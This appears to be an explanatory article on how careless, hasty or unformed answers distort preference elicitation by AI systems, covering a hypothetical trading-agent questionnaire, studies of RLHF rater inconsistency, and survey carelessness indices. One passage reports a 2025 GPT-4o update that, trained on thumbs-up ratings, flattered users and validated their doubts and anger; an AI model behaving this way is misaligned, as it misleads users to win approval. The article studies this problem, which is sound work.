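# Careless and hasty answers when AI systems ask users what they prefer

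## What do AI systems ask their users, and how can an answer mislead?

Preference elicitation means asking people questions, or offering them choices, to learn what they want. Pollsters, economists and financial advisers have done it for decades. AI systems now do it too, because an assistant that writes, shops or invests for someone has to settle many details that the person never mentioned. The answers help only if they carry information about the person, and some do not. People sometimes answer without reading the question, on impulse, or when they have no view.

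Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that in September 2026 the American broker Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers instruct them in plain English, from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to a strategy that runs overnight. Robinhood promises setup "in just a few taps" on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*. Customers approve each trade unless they switch that setting off, and they bear the risk of the agent's orders. Robinhood also lets agents book flights with a virtual credit card, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

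In a fictional but plausible example, an agent of this sort begins by asking a new customer, Ruth, how much risk to take. It asks what she would do if her account lost a fifth of its value in a month. The five options are scored from 1 to 5: sell everything, sell some, wait, buy a little more, or buy a lot more. Ruth taps "buy a lot more" two seconds after the question appears. She answers four similar questions at the same pace, and the agent starts to trade.

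### What the answers control

Ruth has filled in a sign-up questionnaire. The broker Charles Schwab is one of the few firms to publish both its questions and its exact scoring. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) describes Schwab's questionnaire, which has two questions on how long the customer means to invest and five on risk tolerance, which is how much uncertainty or possible loss a person will accept for a better expected result. Advisers commonly use such a score to split the money between shares and safer assets, so a couple of answers can change how a good part of someone's savings is invested.

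A user types written instructions once, and the assistant applies them everywhere. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that custom instructions carry over into every new conversation until the user changes or removes them, and recommends them for stable preferences such as role and tone. Somebody who writes "be brief" in a bad mood will still get brief answers months later if they leave the instruction in place.

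A thumbs-up, or a choice between two responses shown side by side, may be used in training and then affect the responses other users get. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, one of the scores that training pushes the model to raise. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company blamed a combination of changes, but thought the ratings had probably contributed, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable response.

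Other questions come up in the middle of a task. Anthropic's model Claude can ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions at a time, with two to four options each, and the work stops until the user replies. In the standard format, Claude gets each question back with the label of the chosen option or the text the user typed, so an option chosen carefully looks the same as one tapped by accident.

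People may also check an AI system's response less carefully after answering its questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people worked through everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip, with an assistant whose responses the researchers had prepared. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the response followed their answers. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds in the group without questions, and accepted 60% of responses unchanged, compared with 46%. They also accepted more of the responses in which the researchers had planted a mistake (52% compared with 39%). The planted mistakes broke a stated requirement, such as a delivery deadline, but never the preference the person had just given, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that people would overlook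 the consequences of their own careless answers. Participants who answered questions may also have checked less partly because the responses suited them better.

A system can also infer preferences without asking. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may draw preferences from sources including past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that it can use a remembered diet in a restaurant search. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) studied behavioural traces such as mouse movements and gaze. Behaviour varied a great deal between users and depended strongly on the length of the response, so a user who looks at a response for a long time does not necessarily like it. Such signals are appealing because they are plentiful. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, describes explicitly stated preferences as often highly informative but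 sparse.

### Kinds of misleading answer

What the agent has learned about Ruth depends on what happened in those two seconds. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided answering an attitude question into four steps, each of which can go wrong. A person interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the available responses.

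Ruth may have taken none of them. Her thumb was resting near the bottom of the screen, and she would have tapped whatever was there. This is a *careless answer*, meaning that she paid too little attention to the question for her answer to carry information about her. *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) defines careless responding in much the same way. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) reports that 5% to 15% of survey responses may show a notable amount of it, and that far more people answer carelessly for part of a survey.

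She may also have *misread* the question. If she thought it was about one share that had dropped by a fifth, buying more while it was cheap would have sounded sensible. In that case she paid attention and answered truthfully, but she answered a different question.

She may have understood the question but answered based on the first thing that came to mind, a brother who bought during a crash and made money. Ten minutes later she would have remembered that she needs this money for a deposit on a flat next spring. Her answer would then be *hasty*, meaning that she read the question but answered on an impulse she might revise on reflection.

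An *unformed preference* can lead to a misleading answer even when the user is neither lazy nor rushed. Ruth has never owned a share or watched her savings fall, so she has no feeling about it to report and makes up an answer on the spot. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, found this sort of gap even with clothes. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent, and asked them ten questions about features such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, or say that they were unsure and ask for examples or a technical explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after an explanation. That is a generous measure, since any text in the box counted as a preference, including one the participant had just invented. Participants could at least say that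 they didn't know, whereas Ruth had to tap one of the five options on her form.

Alternatively, Ruth may know she would sell but tap "buy a lot more" because a proper investor would. In that case, she has *shaded her answer to look good*, either to herself or to others. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish these as self-deception and impression management, and consider it unclear how far such biases carry over to conversations with an AI.

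Speed alone does not show whether an answer is careless. A customer who has traded for fifteen years and bought through two crashes would also tap "buy a lot more" in two seconds, and that answer would be about as good as the agent could get.

### Satisficing

One explanation from survey research covers several of these cases. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word *satisficing* for settling on the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied it to questionnaires in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). When a question takes real mental work to answer well, some respondents give a merely satisfactory answer. They may search their memory and weigh what they find, but incompletely or in a biased way. They may also skip both steps and pick an answer that looks reasonable.

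Hasty answers mostly come from people who don't finish searching for their preference, and careless answers from people who don't search at all. The theory fits unformed preferences less well, because someone who has not formed a preference may search as hard as anyone and find nothing, so telling her to concentrate would not help.

On Krosnick's account, satisficing becomes more likely as the question gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise. Ruth's question is hard because she has to forecast her own behaviour in a situation she has never been in. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic, and she has little. Her motivation could be high or low. She opened the app to invest but has to answer the questions first, and the product's advertised "just a few taps" suggests that they need little thought. But she is investing her own money, which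 gives her a reason to care that someone filling in a survey for a small fee does not have. Carelessness rates from surveys could therefore be too high or too low for her situation.

### Random and systematic error

Write *t* for the risk tolerance that Ruth would report after calm thought, on the scale from 1 to 5, and *x* for the answer she actually gives. Then

x = t + b + e

where *b* is systematic error and *e* is random error. Together they make up the measurement error, the part of the answer that reflects chance or the wording of the question instead of her preference. Random error comes from things like a slip of the thumb or the morning's news. On another day it would come out differently, as often too high as too low. Systematic error pushes the same way every time, as a confusing phrase does, or a wish to seem bold. (For an unformed preference the equation breaks down, because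 there is no settled *t* to recover.)

Averaging more answers reduces random error, but not systematic error common to all of them. If the random errors are independent, the typical random error in an average of *n* answers is 1/√n of that in one answer. Averaging the answers of a thousand respondents leaves about 3% of the random error, while averaging Ruth's five answers leaves about 45%. Independence is doubtful when someone is tapping through a form, because whatever distracted Ruth at the first question was probably still distracting her at the fifth.

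Random tapping can even bias a score in one direction. Suppose that Ruth is very cautious and her true answer to every question is 1, but she picks among the five options at random. Her expected score is 3, and she is likely to end up with a medium-risk portfolio or a riskier one. Bowling and colleagues describe the same effect in groups. Most people like their jobs and score well above the midpoint of a job satisfaction scale, whereas inattentive respondents as a group score near the midpoint, so they make a workforce look less satisfied than it is.

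Random error lowers a measurement's *reliability*, the extent to which the same person, with the same preferences, would get the same result again. Systematic error can leave reliability intact but badly reduce *validity*, the extent to which the result reflects what the questioner wanted to measure. If Ruth misreads the question today, she will probably misread it next week, and if she shades her answer once, she will shade it again. Asking her the same question twice may therefore expose a careless answer or an unformed preference, but it would tend to confirm an answer that was shaded or based on a misreading. It would also miss a careless user who always taps the bottom option.

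### Cleaning a data set and serving one person

Much of the advice on careless answers comes from people who analyse surveys, and it relies on excluding careless respondents, which a product cannot do with its users. Ward and Meade review ways to prevent careless responding, identify it and clean it from data sets. Zheng and colleagues analysed 180 of the 188 people who finished their experiment, excluding eight who failed attention checks, which are questions with a known correct answer that show whether someone is reading. The study then had no need to know what those eight people wanted. Exclusion has a drawback even in research, because careless respondents are not a random subset, and *Careless Responding*, a project brief from Transformative Work Design, points out that removing them changes the sample.

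A broker cannot exclude Ruth in this way. She has opened an account, and the agent will trade at some level of risk however it interprets her answers. Robinhood told Roberts that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version of the tool. If the low end of the survey range, 5%, applied to them, that would be about 7,500 people. Whether it does is unknown, but each of those people would need an agent that suits them. The usual statistical signs of carelessness are also hard to detect in only five answers.

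Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the average preference may fail individual users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physical therapist and a patient without medical training who both ask an assistant how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain steps, so an answer based on the average preference may suit neither. A survey researcher who wants the average can let errors in opposite directions cancel out, but Ruth gains nothing if her agent takes too much risk while another customer's takes too little.

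A misleading answer can do more damage when the system asks only a few questions. Bose and colleagues allow their system five per task, although it tracks 15 possible preferences, of which a typical user cares about two to four. The system infers the rest from patterns among other users. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so the system uses each answer to revise its estimates of the other preferences. In tests, its responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning. But the users in those tests were simulations that answered briefly and gave their actual preferences. One wrong answer from a careless user would also distort the system's estimates of preferences it never asked about.

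The obvious alternative to excluding Ruth is to ask her again. That may be enough if she was distracted the first time, but if she has no settled view, she may improvise her second answer as much as her first. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without waiting for a request, makes the related point that inconsistent choices do not always call for more personalization, and that further questions may not make the assistant's predictions more stable.

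## How unreliable are the answers people give about AI responses?

Roughly one respondent in ten answers ordinary surveys carelessly, but estimates vary widely. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) cites earlier estimates from 3% to 46%, with 8% to 12% the most common range. In the study's own sample of 1,112 Turkish university students, 11.3% chose another answer when an item in a paper questionnaire told them to choose "Neutral".

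Paid online participants do about as badly. *Careless responding in crowdsourced alcohol research* (Jones, Earnest and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 studies and estimated that 11.7% of participants answered carelessly. But that estimate drops to 8.9% without three outlying studies, and rises to 18.6% after a standard correction for studies that seem to be missing from the published record.

Estimates vary partly because researchers define carelessness differently. Ward and Meade count only inattention, whereas Jones and colleagues count any behaviour, intended or not, that produces data that misrepresent the person. Under that wider definition, Ruth's answer would count as careless even if she had read the question closely but misunderstood it.

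The cut-off for removing respondents matters even more. Raynes and Marlar's *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels* describes an experiment in which the polling company Gallup checked 6,178 respondents for 20 possible warning signs, such as finishing too fast. From the same set of responses, removing everyone with ten or more warning signs cut the sample by 1%, a threshold of six cut it by 10%, and a threshold of two cut it by 44%.

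Jones and colleagues found higher rates of careless answers in studies with more check questions. One study in their review used a single check question, "When was the last time you flew to Mars?", and flagged 4 of 812 people. Another used four checks, including the statement "I have never brushed my teeth", and flagged 899 of 1,647. The two studies recruited people from different platforms, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

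These rates describe surveys in general. People who judge AI responses can also be unreliable because they may have no settled view, even after reading every word.

### The same rater, the same response, a different score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a language model's responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

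Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these judgments are not preferences. They tested this by checking whether raters were consistent with themselves in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. In the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), raters based in the United States scored the harmfulness of prompts, not model responses, from 0 to 100.

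Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning, then compared the scores that the same person had given to both. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683), as were 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673).

They then looked for the clearest cases in PRISM, where one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and sorted them by likely cause.

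| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real view | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: a view put together on the spot | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
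| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are both unformed preferences, but a constructed preference contains some information. For example, the person who scored the Kanye West reply may have valued its balance on one occasion and disliked its evasiveness on the other, and may care about both.

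Finally, using PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. If these results hold, inconsistency is partly systematic error.

### How far to trust these numbers

The examples are more convincing than the overall rates. In PRISM, all but one of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the rest, the rater may have liked one response better than the other. An appendix reports that 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent under the same similarity threshold. Those pairs were also matched by prompt, so many of the inconsistencies may be honest judgments of different responses. Neither 20% nor 55% is a good estimate of how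 often people contradict themselves.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. For four of those pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. In 106 comparisons, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The headline count of 240 inconsistent comparisons still includes these 106. Without them, it falls to 134, or 20% of all comparisons.

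The other three pairs give a fairer test, because the two prompts in each made essentially the same request in different words. In 17% of comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points, and in another 12% they differed by 16 to 30. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that judgment is open to dispute. For example, one rater scored two prompts about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0, but raters as a group also scored the second prompt lower, averaging 65 compared with 80 for the first. The second prompt's wording may have misled many of them in the same direction, or they may have seen a real difference that the researcher did not.

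Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app had almost equal average scores (48 and 49), yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences are harder to explain away because they cancelled out in the average, as random error does. A developer who looked only at averages would have missed them.

Classifying exact repeats avoids comparing different items, but there were only 44 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The cases may also not be independent, because three scores for one greeting make three pairs, so one person could account for several cases. The researchers only classified repeats with a large gap, so 57% is the share of these contradictions, not of all ratings, that don't reflect a real view.

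The classification also rests on judgment. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference that would explain the scores, and they mostly could not for greetings and thanks. All 18 cases with such generic content ended up in that category. Ghafouri and colleagues see this strong link between content and category as a sign that their categories capture something real, but their method nearly guarantees it. There are also other explanations for some of the scores. A rater might give a polite reply to a thank-you 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and later give it 50 because there is nothing to get excited about. (The 10 for a friendly greeting is harder to defend.)

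The 18.6% figure depends on a different meaning of "inconsistent". For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones could therefore count as inconsistent, and would also give lower harm scores on average.

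The flips came from simulations that drew five raters at a time. Majority verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the simulations drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts are evidently so close that any change of raters can flip them. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

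### Is it all inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention, though a simpler explanation, would not fully explain why raters are inconsistent. They say the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. If inattention were the only cause, developers could write clearer instructions, remove the careless raters and stop worrying about whether people have preferences.

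They give no separate figures for the raters who passed, so the first part of the reply is hard to assess. Passing a check also shows only that a rater was reading at that moment. Ertuna and colleagues note that a person's carelessness can come and go even during one survey. A rater can easily pass a check and then stop paying attention during a series of greetings.

The second part of the reply is more convincing about the effect of wording than about the effect of content. Random tapping would not make a whole group score one reactor prompt 15 points below the other. But people may well pay least attention to the dullest exchanges, so inattention could also produce erratic scores for greetings.

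Carelessness may have caused more than the 9% of contradictions that the table attributes to it. That category includes only cases where carelessness was visible because a rater gave a decent score to an obvious failure. Someone who dragged the slider at random after a good greeting would be classed as having a non-attitude. The classification shows that inattention need not explain all the contradictions, but it can't be used to estimate how many inattention does explain.

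In a small retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, whereas random choices would match about 50% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers had removed failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour from their main data, but still tested their models only on the strong preferences.

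Even a perfectly measured 68% could mean very different things. Suppose that people have a settled preference about every pair, and each answer matches it with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. So everyone could have a firm view and report it correctly four times out of five. But the same 68% would arise if people had an unshakeable view on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64%. A third possibility is that some of them changed their minds in three days for good reasons.

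One retest suggests that people can judge AI responses quite steadily when the question is clear. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they saw some pairs again in reverse order, and all the new ratings were within one point of the originals. One point is a quarter of that scale's range, so this is a looser standard than 15 points out of 100. People can also check similarity by comparing the two texts, whereas a preference has to come from the rater.

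*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a response they have just chosen is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people each saw 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. For some pairs, they then explained their choice on a page that showed only the response they had picked. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the rejected one as specific and accurate, citing a detail that appeared only there.

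That participant was clearly reading. They would probably have passed an attention check on the same page, and their explanation would have looked like further evidence of care. But Wu's experiment does not show that people had no preference when they chose. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, even if only in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have forgotten two short texts that meant little to them, or trusted the page more than their memory.

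### What an attention check leaves in

If Ruth's broker adds a question telling customers to tap the second option, and Ruth does, the broker learns that she was reading but not whether she has any settled view about losing a fifth of her savings.

Suppose that of 1,000 customers, 100 answer carelessly, 250 read the question but have no settled view, and 650 report a real preference. A perfect check would catch all 100 careless customers and raise no false alarms. This would reduce the share of answers that don't reflect a real preference from 35% to 28%, because the 250 customers with no settled view would still be among the 900 who pass. If the broker treats a pass as proof of a preference, it will trust those 250 answers more than it should.

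A system also cannot easily identify unreliable people in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no clear split between reliable and unreliable raters. Different causes of inconsistency also call for different responses. A careless rater may do better after a break. A system could ask someone torn between balance and evasiveness about each separately, and perhaps should not ask a person with no view about a greeting to score it out of 100.

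If unreliable answers reach training, the usual tests may not reveal them. Wu trained reward models on real preference data after reversing some of the choices. Reversing 10% of choices corresponds to about 20% random answers, because a random answer matches the rater's real preference half the time. With 10% reversed, one model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell by just 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses, which is the signal that later training uses. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

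It matters which answers are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of choices where the responses were hardest to tell apart, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% where they were easiest to tell apart left most of it intact. The ten people in the retest also contradicted themselves most on close choices, which can be hard even for people who are paying attention.

Repeating questions can reveal some problems that attention checks miss. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that judging one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. At those rates, a rater would have to score roughly 200 to 400 items, far more than the five questions Ruth's agent asked her.

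## Which patterns in the answers reveal carelessness?

Suppose Ruth taps the bottom option for all five of her broker's questions. She gets the highest possible risk score, but so would a bold customer who had read every word. If the broker had put the boldest option at the top in two of the questions, the same taps would have scored 5, 5, 1, 5, 1. Her answers would then have contradicted each other, giving the broker a reason to doubt them.

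Survey researchers have built more than a dozen *indices* on ideas like this. An index gives each respondent a score that tends to be higher (or lower) for careless people, and the researcher flags anyone past a chosen cut-off. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* sorts the indices into three groups, which detect answers that are too consistent, too inconsistent, or too unlike everyone else's. Each index is sensitive to only one kind of carelessness, so researchers generally recommend using several.

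### Answers that are too alike

The *longest run* is the largest number of identical answers in a row. In the sequence 2-4-4-4-4-1-3, the longest run is four answers long. This index detects *straightlining*, or choosing the same option repeatedly, but misses almost all other careless patterns. For example, someone who alternates between 4 and 5 never has a run longer than one.

Researchers disagree about how long a run has to be before it is suspicious. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* cites one study that recommended a cut-off of seven and another that found it difficult to set one. Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, suggest asking which answers a conscientious person could not give. A cheerful person might honestly give the same answer to every question about positive feelings, but would be very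 unlikely to do so throughout a broad personality test. Bowling and colleagues likewise recommend the index only for consecutive questions that cover at least two different topics. Ruth's run of five on a single topic is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

*Variability within a person* is the standard deviation of one person's answers:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1) ]

Here xᵢ is the answer to question *i*, x̄ is the person's average answer, and *k* is the number of questions. Bowling and colleagues give examples for 20 questions with five options each. Twenty identical answers have a variability of 0. Changing one answer by a point breaks the run but raises variability only to 0.22. Alternating between 1 and 2 gives 0.51, still far below the maximum of 2.05. Low variability therefore reveals some near-straightlining that the longest run does not. But alternating between 1 and 5 gives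 the highest possible variability, and some researchers treat high values as the warning sign instead.

Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, in *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*, proposed an index called Laz.R (for "lazy respondents") that catches zigzags as well as straight lines. It measures how well each answer predicts the next one, using a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The calculation has three steps:

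1. Count how often each answer comes straight after each other answer. Call the number of times that *j* follows *i* nᵢⱼ.
2. Divide nᵢⱼ by the number of times that any answer follows *i*. This gives the probability pᵢⱼ that *j* comes next.
3. Multiply each count by its probability, add up the results, and divide by the number of transitions, which is one less than the number of questions, *N*.

Laz.R = Σ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ / (N − 1)

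A straightliner gets a Laz.R score of 1, because each answer perfectly predicts the next. In an example from the paper, a respondent zigzags 1-2-3-4-3-2-1 through 50 questions with four options. A 1 is always followed by a 2 and a 4 by a 3, but a 2 or 3 can lead either up or down, so the score is 0.67. Someone tapping at random would average about 0.31, which is no more suspicious than a careful respondent's score. Laz.R therefore can't detect random answers, as Biemann and colleagues confirmed with simulated respondents.

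Laz.R is also useless on a form as short as Ruth's. Suppose a careful customer answers 2-4-3-1-5. Each answer occurs only once, so each of the first four is always followed by the same answer, and Laz.R is exactly 1. She gets the same score as a straightliner, even though her five answers are all different. Biemann and colleagues recommend at least 20 questions.

With enough questions, the Laz.R index can find people whose answers look wrong. Biemann and colleagues applied it to 874,434 people who had completed a 50-item personality questionnaire. The five traits it measures should be largely independent, but their average correlation was 0.37 among the 5% of respondents with the highest Laz.R scores, compared with 0.13 among most respondents. In a second dataset, on occupational interests, the flagged respondents had higher reliability than the rest, at 0.92 to 0.96 compared with 0.82 to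 0.89. This questionnaire had no reversed items, so anyone who kept choosing the same option appeared perfectly consistent. A company that checked only reliability would have mistaken the careless users' answers for the best data.

Straightliners also tend to choose the midpoint or an end of the scale. In the personality data, 1,672 people gave the same answer to all 50 items. About 41% of them chose the midpoint and 53% chose one of the two ends. Random tapping pulls a score towards the middle of the scale, but a straightliner on a risk questionnaire could easily get the most cautious or the boldest portfolio.

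### Answers that contradict each other

A *consistency check* compares two answers that should agree. One question might ask Ruth how strongly she agrees that she would buy more shares after a crash, and another how strongly she agrees that she would sell. Both answers are scored from 1 to 5. The broker reverses the second score by subtracting it from 6, and accepts the pair if the two scores then differ by at most one point.

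A person who taps at random produces one of 25 equally likely combinations. The scores are identical in five of them and differ by one in eight, so 13 of the 25, or 52%, pass a single check. If the errors are independent, about 7% of random tappers (0.52⁴) pass four checks.

But four checks need eight questions. A form with six questions has room for only three separate pairs, which would let through 14% of random tappers and cover only three topics. Careful users will sometimes fail too. If they fail any given pair 10% of the time (an invented figure), 27% of them will fail at least one of the three. If the broker flagged only people who fail two or more pairs, false alarms would drop to about 3%, but 53% of random tappers would get through. Anybody who always taps the middle option passes every pair, so neither rule would flag them.

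Longer questionnaires allow a finer version of the same check. The researcher finds pairs of items whose answers correlate strongly across the whole sample, often using a threshold of 0.6, and then calculates the correlation between each person's answers to the first and second items across those pairs. The correlation should be clearly positive for items with similar meanings (*psychometric synonyms*) and clearly negative for opposites (*psychometric antonyms*). Random answers give a correlation near zero.

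This version can't detect straightlining, because identical answers have no variation and so no correlation can be calculated. Strong pairs can also be scarce. In the 50-item personality questionnaire, Biemann and colleagues found no pair of opposites that reached the usual threshold. *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* describes pairing items by meaning instead, such as "happy" with "sad". A product with a new form would have to start with pairs like these, because it has no past answers to correlate.

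*Even-odd consistency* uses whole scales instead of pairs. A scale is a set of items that measure one thing, such as extraversion. The researcher splits each scale into its even-numbered and odd-numbered items and scores each half. Each person then has one list of even-half scores and one list of odd-half scores, and the index is the correlation between the two lists. A careful person who scores high on the even half of extraversion should also score high on the odd half. A newer version averages over many random splits, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary division.

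The calculation requires at least three scales, but three are not really enough, because about a quarter of people with unrelated scores would show a correlation above 0.7 by chance. Careful people whose true scores are similar on every scale can also show little correlation, because small errors can wipe it out.

### Answers unlike other people's

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a person's set of answers lies from the average set, allowing for which answers usually go together:

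D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

The vector *x* contains the person's answers and μ the average answers. *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much the answers to each question vary and how answers to different questions vary together. Suppose that answers to two risk questions have a correlation of 0.8. One customer is one standard deviation above average on both questions, and another is one above on the first and one below on the second. Each answer is equally far from its average, but D² is about 1.1 for the first customer and 10 for the second, whose combination of answers is much rarer.

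The index catches many random answerers but misses people who keep tapping an option near the average. When Biemann and colleagues added artificial respondents to the personality data, it flagged those who answered all 1s but not those who answered all 4s. The index would probably also miss Ruth's five bold answers, since people who are bold on one risk question are often bold on the others. A simpler related measure, the *person-total correlation*, checks whether someone's answers rise and fall from question to question as the average respondent's do.

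*Person-fit statistics* compare someone's answers with what a model of the questionnaire predicts. One kind counts Guttman errors. More people would hold their shares after a 5% fall than after a 40% fall, so a customer who would sell after the small fall but hold after the large one has rejected the popular choice and made the unpopular one. That is one error. Another kind first estimates the person's underlying trait θ, such as risk tolerance, and then asks how probable their actual answers are for somebody with that trait:

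l = Σ log P(xᵢ | θ)

l_z = (l − E[l]) / SD[l]

Here E[l] and SD[l] are the average and standard deviation of *l* for people with the same θ. A large negative l_z means the answers are surprising. These statistics need a model fitted to many earlier respondents, and, like Mahalanobis distance, they missed the straight line of 4s.

None of these methods can distinguish a careless person from an unusual one. A retired firefighter with a secure pension would look like she was tapping at random if she truthfully said that she would panic at a small loss, because it would mean she had picked a bad company, but sit out a large one, because everyone else would be losing money too.

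### Questions with a known answer

Attention checks come in two main forms. An *instructed item* specifies which option to choose. A *bogus item*, such as "I work 14 months in a year", has only one sensible answer. Researchers count the failed checks. Bowling and colleagues advise spreading several checks evenly through the questionnaire.

Someone who taps at random passes an instructed item with five options 20% of the time, and two such items 4% of the time. Bogus items catch fewer random answers because any disagreement with a false statement usually counts as a pass, so half of random answers pass on a six-point scale. Someone who always taps "strongly disagree" passes every bogus item that is false, so Bowling and colleagues recommend mixing in some that are obviously true.

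Experienced respondents learn to spot instructed items. Biemann and colleagues gave a deliberately long and tedious questionnaire to 465 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Several workers chose 4 for item after item, switched to the requested option at each instructed item, and then went back to 4. These workers also agreed with statements such as "I have never used a computer". They were evidently scanning for anything that could cost them their payment. Ruth has no payment to protect, so a broker may learn more from an instructed item than a researcher does.

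Researchers can also ask people directly whether they paid attention. Denison and Wiernik cite a 2012 study by Meade and Craig in which a single question about the quality of a person's own data identified a high percentage of careless respondents. But someone who isn't reading the questions may give any answer to that one too. The personality data include only people who confirmed at the end that they had answered accurately, yet 1,672 of them chose the same option 50 times in a row. Because the questionnaire had 24 reversed items, almost none of them can have meant those answers. A stricter method is to ask multiple-choice questions afterwards about what the questionnaire contained, but on a five-question form this could take longer than the form itself.

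### Do the indices work on real people?

To test an index, researchers need to know who was careless. One solution is to simulate careless people on a computer. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, for example, simulated random, midpoint and fixed-pattern answerers, who made up 5%, 10% or 15% of a sample. The paper acknowledged that such simulations can be criticised for their idealised response patterns. Another simulation study, *Methods of Detecting Insufficient Effort Responding*, examined how the choice of method affects the properties of the resulting test scores. According to Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, that study supported most of the indices described above, including the longest run and variability. But they also cite an experiment in which the indices detected far fewer careless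 people when the careless answers came from humans instead of a random number generator.

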